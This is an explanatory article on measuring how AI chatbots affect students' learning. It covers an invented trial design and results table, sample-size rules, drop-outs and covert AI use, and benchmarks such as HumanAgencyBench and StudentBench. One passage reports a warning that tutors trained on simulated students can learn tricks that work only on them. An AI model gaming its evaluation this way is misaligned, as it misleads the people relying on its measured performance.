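The planted errors should all be on a topic that the later tests don't cover. Otherwise, students might do badly on those tests because the AI taught them a wrong method, which was one possible explanation for the harm from GPT Base in Turkey. Saving the errors for the last session keeps them from making students warier earlier in the trial. The university should warn students beforehand that the AI can be wrong, and correct the errors afterwards.

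Here are some invented results.

| Measure | What it tests | Textbook | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics pre-test | Starting level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hours of practice | Time saved | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Score during practice | Assisted performance | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| Gave the planted wrong answer | Accepting errors | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Unaided test after two days | Lost practice | 65% | 57% | 66% |
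| Predicted score on that test | Misjudging oneself | 66% | 66% | 67% |
| Problems in a new setting | Transfer | 50% | 43% | 51% |
| Puzzles skipped | Giving up sooner | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Unaided test after three months | Lasting loss | 55% | 49% | 56% |
| School algebra, before and after | Deskilling | 82%, 81% | 82%, 80% | 82%, 81% |
| Mistakes found in an AI's analysis | Ability to check AI | 52% | 42% | 53% |

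During practice, the plain chatbot seems to be the best choice and the textbook the worst. But when tested without AI, students who practiced with the plain chatbot score eight points lower than the textbook group after two days and six points lower after three months. Annoyance at losing the chatbot would have passed by three months, so it doesn't explain the later gap. These students skip about as many puzzles as everyone else, so lost practice explains their results better than a general unwillingness to try. Their algebra has hardly changed, so their lower scores come from failing to learn the new material rather than from losing earlier skills.

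They also expected to score 66 percent but scored 57, so they probably won't see any need to catch up. On the questions with planted errors, 60 percent of the chatbot group gave the planted wrong answer, but a quarter of the textbook group reached the same answer without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 35 of the 60 percentage points.

The guarded tutor raises practice scores by 20 points and later scores by only one. It does no harm, but a university that bought it because of the practice scores would be disappointed.

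The difference in practice time complicates the case against the plain chatbot. Between the pre-test and the final test, the textbook group gained 15 points in ten hours of practice and the plain chatbot group gained nine points in six, so both gained 1.5 points an hour. If the chatbot users spent the other four hours learning chemistry, they may have lost nothing overall. The university would need to ask how students used the time, or look at their results in other courses.

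Different results would suggest different remedies. If the chatbot users had skipped 25 percent of the puzzles, the university should worry about their persistence, and more statistics practice might not be enough. If they had correctly predicted their score of 57 percent, the university might only need to give them time to revise.

### How many people it would take

A trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. For a comparison between two groups of equal size, a useful rule is:

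- People needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A study that follows the rule has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual one-in-twenty significance threshold. The 16 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, rounded up, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for that threshold and that chance.

The study would need about 29 people per group to detect an effect of 0.74, 100 for an effect of 0.4 and 400 for an effect of 0.2, since halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

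If scores in the invented trial had a standard deviation of 20 points, the eight-point gap after two days would be an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and 100 students per group would be enough to detect it. The six-point gap after three months would be an effect of 0.3, which would require 178 per group. If a quarter of the students dropped out before the three-month test, the university would have to recruit about 240 per group, or 720 in total.

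The rule also gives the smallest effect that a study had a good chance of detecting, which is 4 divided by the square root of the group size.

| Study | People per group (roughly) | Smallest effect it could reliably detect | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 26 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| UMass Amherst | 28 | 0.75 | None detected |
| Barcaui | 42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 105 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
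| Liu and colleagues (second experiment) | 290 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Most of these studies were slightly too small for the effects they reported. Small studies tend to detect an effect only when chance has exaggerated it, so the true effects may be smaller. Because of this risk, Shen and Tamkin halved the effect of 1.7 from their 20-person pilot to 0.85 when planning the main study, but the main study found an even smaller effect.

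A small study that finds no effect isn't good evidence that AI is harmless. The study of the UMass Amherst course could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. To show that two methods work about equally well, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this when it compared AI tutors with human tutors, setting the limit at a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 percentage points. Students with AI tutors improved by 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, and the plausible range, from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more, was within that limit.

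The rule assumes that researchers assign people one by one. The Turkish trial assigned whole classes, and students in the same class tend to get similar results because they share a teacher. If differences between classes of 20 accounted for a tenth of the variation in scores, about 1,000 students would provide only as much information as 345 students assigned individually (1,000 ÷ 2.9). A pre-test can offset some of this loss. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them would cut the number of people needed by about half.

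### Secret AI use, drop-outs and outdated models

People in the comparison group may use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so. The researchers gave stricter warnings in their next pilot, but about 25 percent still used it, some of them on the quiz as well. Shen and Tamkin found no further cheating once they began recording people's screens.

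If students in the comparison group secretly use AI, its effects will look smaller, whether they are good or bad. Suppose AI lowered scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and 30 percent of the comparison group used it in the same way as the AI group. The measured effect would be only 0.28, and detecting it would take about 204 people per group instead of 100. Nobody can supervise students' homework for four weeks, so the university should at least supervise the tests and ask students what they used, with no penalty for admitting it.

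Drop-outs distort the results most when more people leave one group than another. Suppose 100 students in the plain chatbot group would have averaged 57 percent on the last test, but 20 who would have averaged 37 percent leave before taking it. The remaining 80 average 62 percent. If nobody leaves the textbook group, its lead shrinks from eight points to three, although the chatbot did just as much harm. The university could pay people to come back for the last test. It should also compare the pre-test scores of those who left and those who stayed.

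AI models also change faster than researchers can publish, as happened with the Trio trial. Northcutt and colleagues give this as a reason for not testing what their students remembered months later. They added new models as these came out during the study, which helps, and a test after two weeks would have barely delayed their results. Some findings should last longer than others. Better models will make fewer mistakes for students to copy, but students who have a model do their exercises will still miss the practice.

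Finally, researchers can make the mistake of choosing a test that rewards mainly what AI does well. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 students that researchers at Bocconi University ran with the company. According to OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education*, access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of students' work on an assignment, while training in critical thinking made the work more original. If the researchers had marked only quality and coherence, they would have missed much of the training's effect.

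### Testing the AI instead of the people

Testing how an AI model responds is much cheaper than following hundreds of students. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on whether they support people's ability to shape their own future. It used 3,000 simulated requests, divided equally among six behaviours, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user.

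In one test of encouraging learning, a student asks why a statistic called adjusted R-squared falls as she adds variables to a model. She wants the chatbot to walk her through the problem without explaining the answer directly. Each reply starts with ten points. It loses seven for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions, among other deductions, and can't go below zero. The average score was 33.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62.0 percent, and GPT-5 scored 42.9 percent. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

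Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, gave the scores. Its scores agreed moderately well with the average rating from 468 people, and better than those people's ratings agreed with one another. But scores from different AI judges agreed less on encouraging learning than on leaving decisions to the user, perhaps because it is harder to judge when an explanation reveals too much.

The test also covers only part of the problem. Its simulated students ask the chatbot to guide them, while the students most at risk ask for the answer. A model could score 100 percent and still write the whole essay for anyone who requested it. Withholding the answer isn't always good, since a programmer with a broken website may need to get it working more than to learn how to fix it. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the benchmark as a leaderboard and call for randomized trials of the behaviours it measures.

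Other benchmarks are even further from real learning. The Pedagogy Benchmark, described in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), tests models with questions from a Chilean exam for teachers, so it measures what a model knows about teaching, not how it teaches. *TeachBench* (2026) scores models by how much their students improve, but the students are also AI models, which *TeachBench* acknowledges may not reflect how people learn.

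A simulated student may already be able to give the answer it is supposed to be learning, or its confusion may be fake. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained on simulated students can learn tricks that work only on them. A simulated student also has no reason to close the hint and open another chatbot, as a real student might.

Even a good measure of a real chatbot's replies may be a poor predictor of learning. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) rated 14,637 replies to students in a university AI course by how much of the work they did for the student. More than 95 percent explained an approach or solved the problem outright. But once the researchers accounted for students' earlier results and what they had asked, knowing how much help students had received hardly improved predictions of their scores on three exams taken without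 AI. Because nearly all the replies fell into the two most helpful categories, the researchers had little chance to see the effect of less help.

StudentBench allows a more direct comparison because it includes both ratings of AI tutors and tests of real people. Northcutt and colleagues had students spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. The students took a test without AI, with questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. Those who had AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos.

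Expert tutors had separately compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the researchers had scored their conversations for signs of good teaching. Some models that ranked poorly still helped students about as much as human tutors. A school that chose its tutor from these rankings might pay more for no extra learning. But the study had no group that practised alone, so part of the six points may have come from the practice itself.

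Developers have begun to build their own measures. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) introduces the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which uses AI to find and score moments in students' chats when they might be learning. The suite also tracks changes in areas such as persistence and how students plan their work. It includes standard tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking, and can add exam results where schools provide them.

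OpenAI developed the suite after a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions and hints, with more than 300 college students. Those with study mode scored roughly 15 percent higher than the others on a microeconomics exam, but did not do clearly better in neuroscience. OpenAI argues that exams miss much of how AI affects learning over time. A commentator at Durham University is suspicious of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works.

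OpenAI is right that one exam can't detect every effect in the invented trial above. But a company with a dozen measures can usually find one that has improved, and a student's chats can't show how she performs without the chatbot. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by announcing in advance which results would count as harm and having outsiders test students without AI. It is validating its suite of measures in Estonia with the University of Tartu and Stanford, in a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. With that many students, the researchers could detect even a small loss of ability, provided they test students without ChatGPT and include a comparison group that doesn't actually use it.
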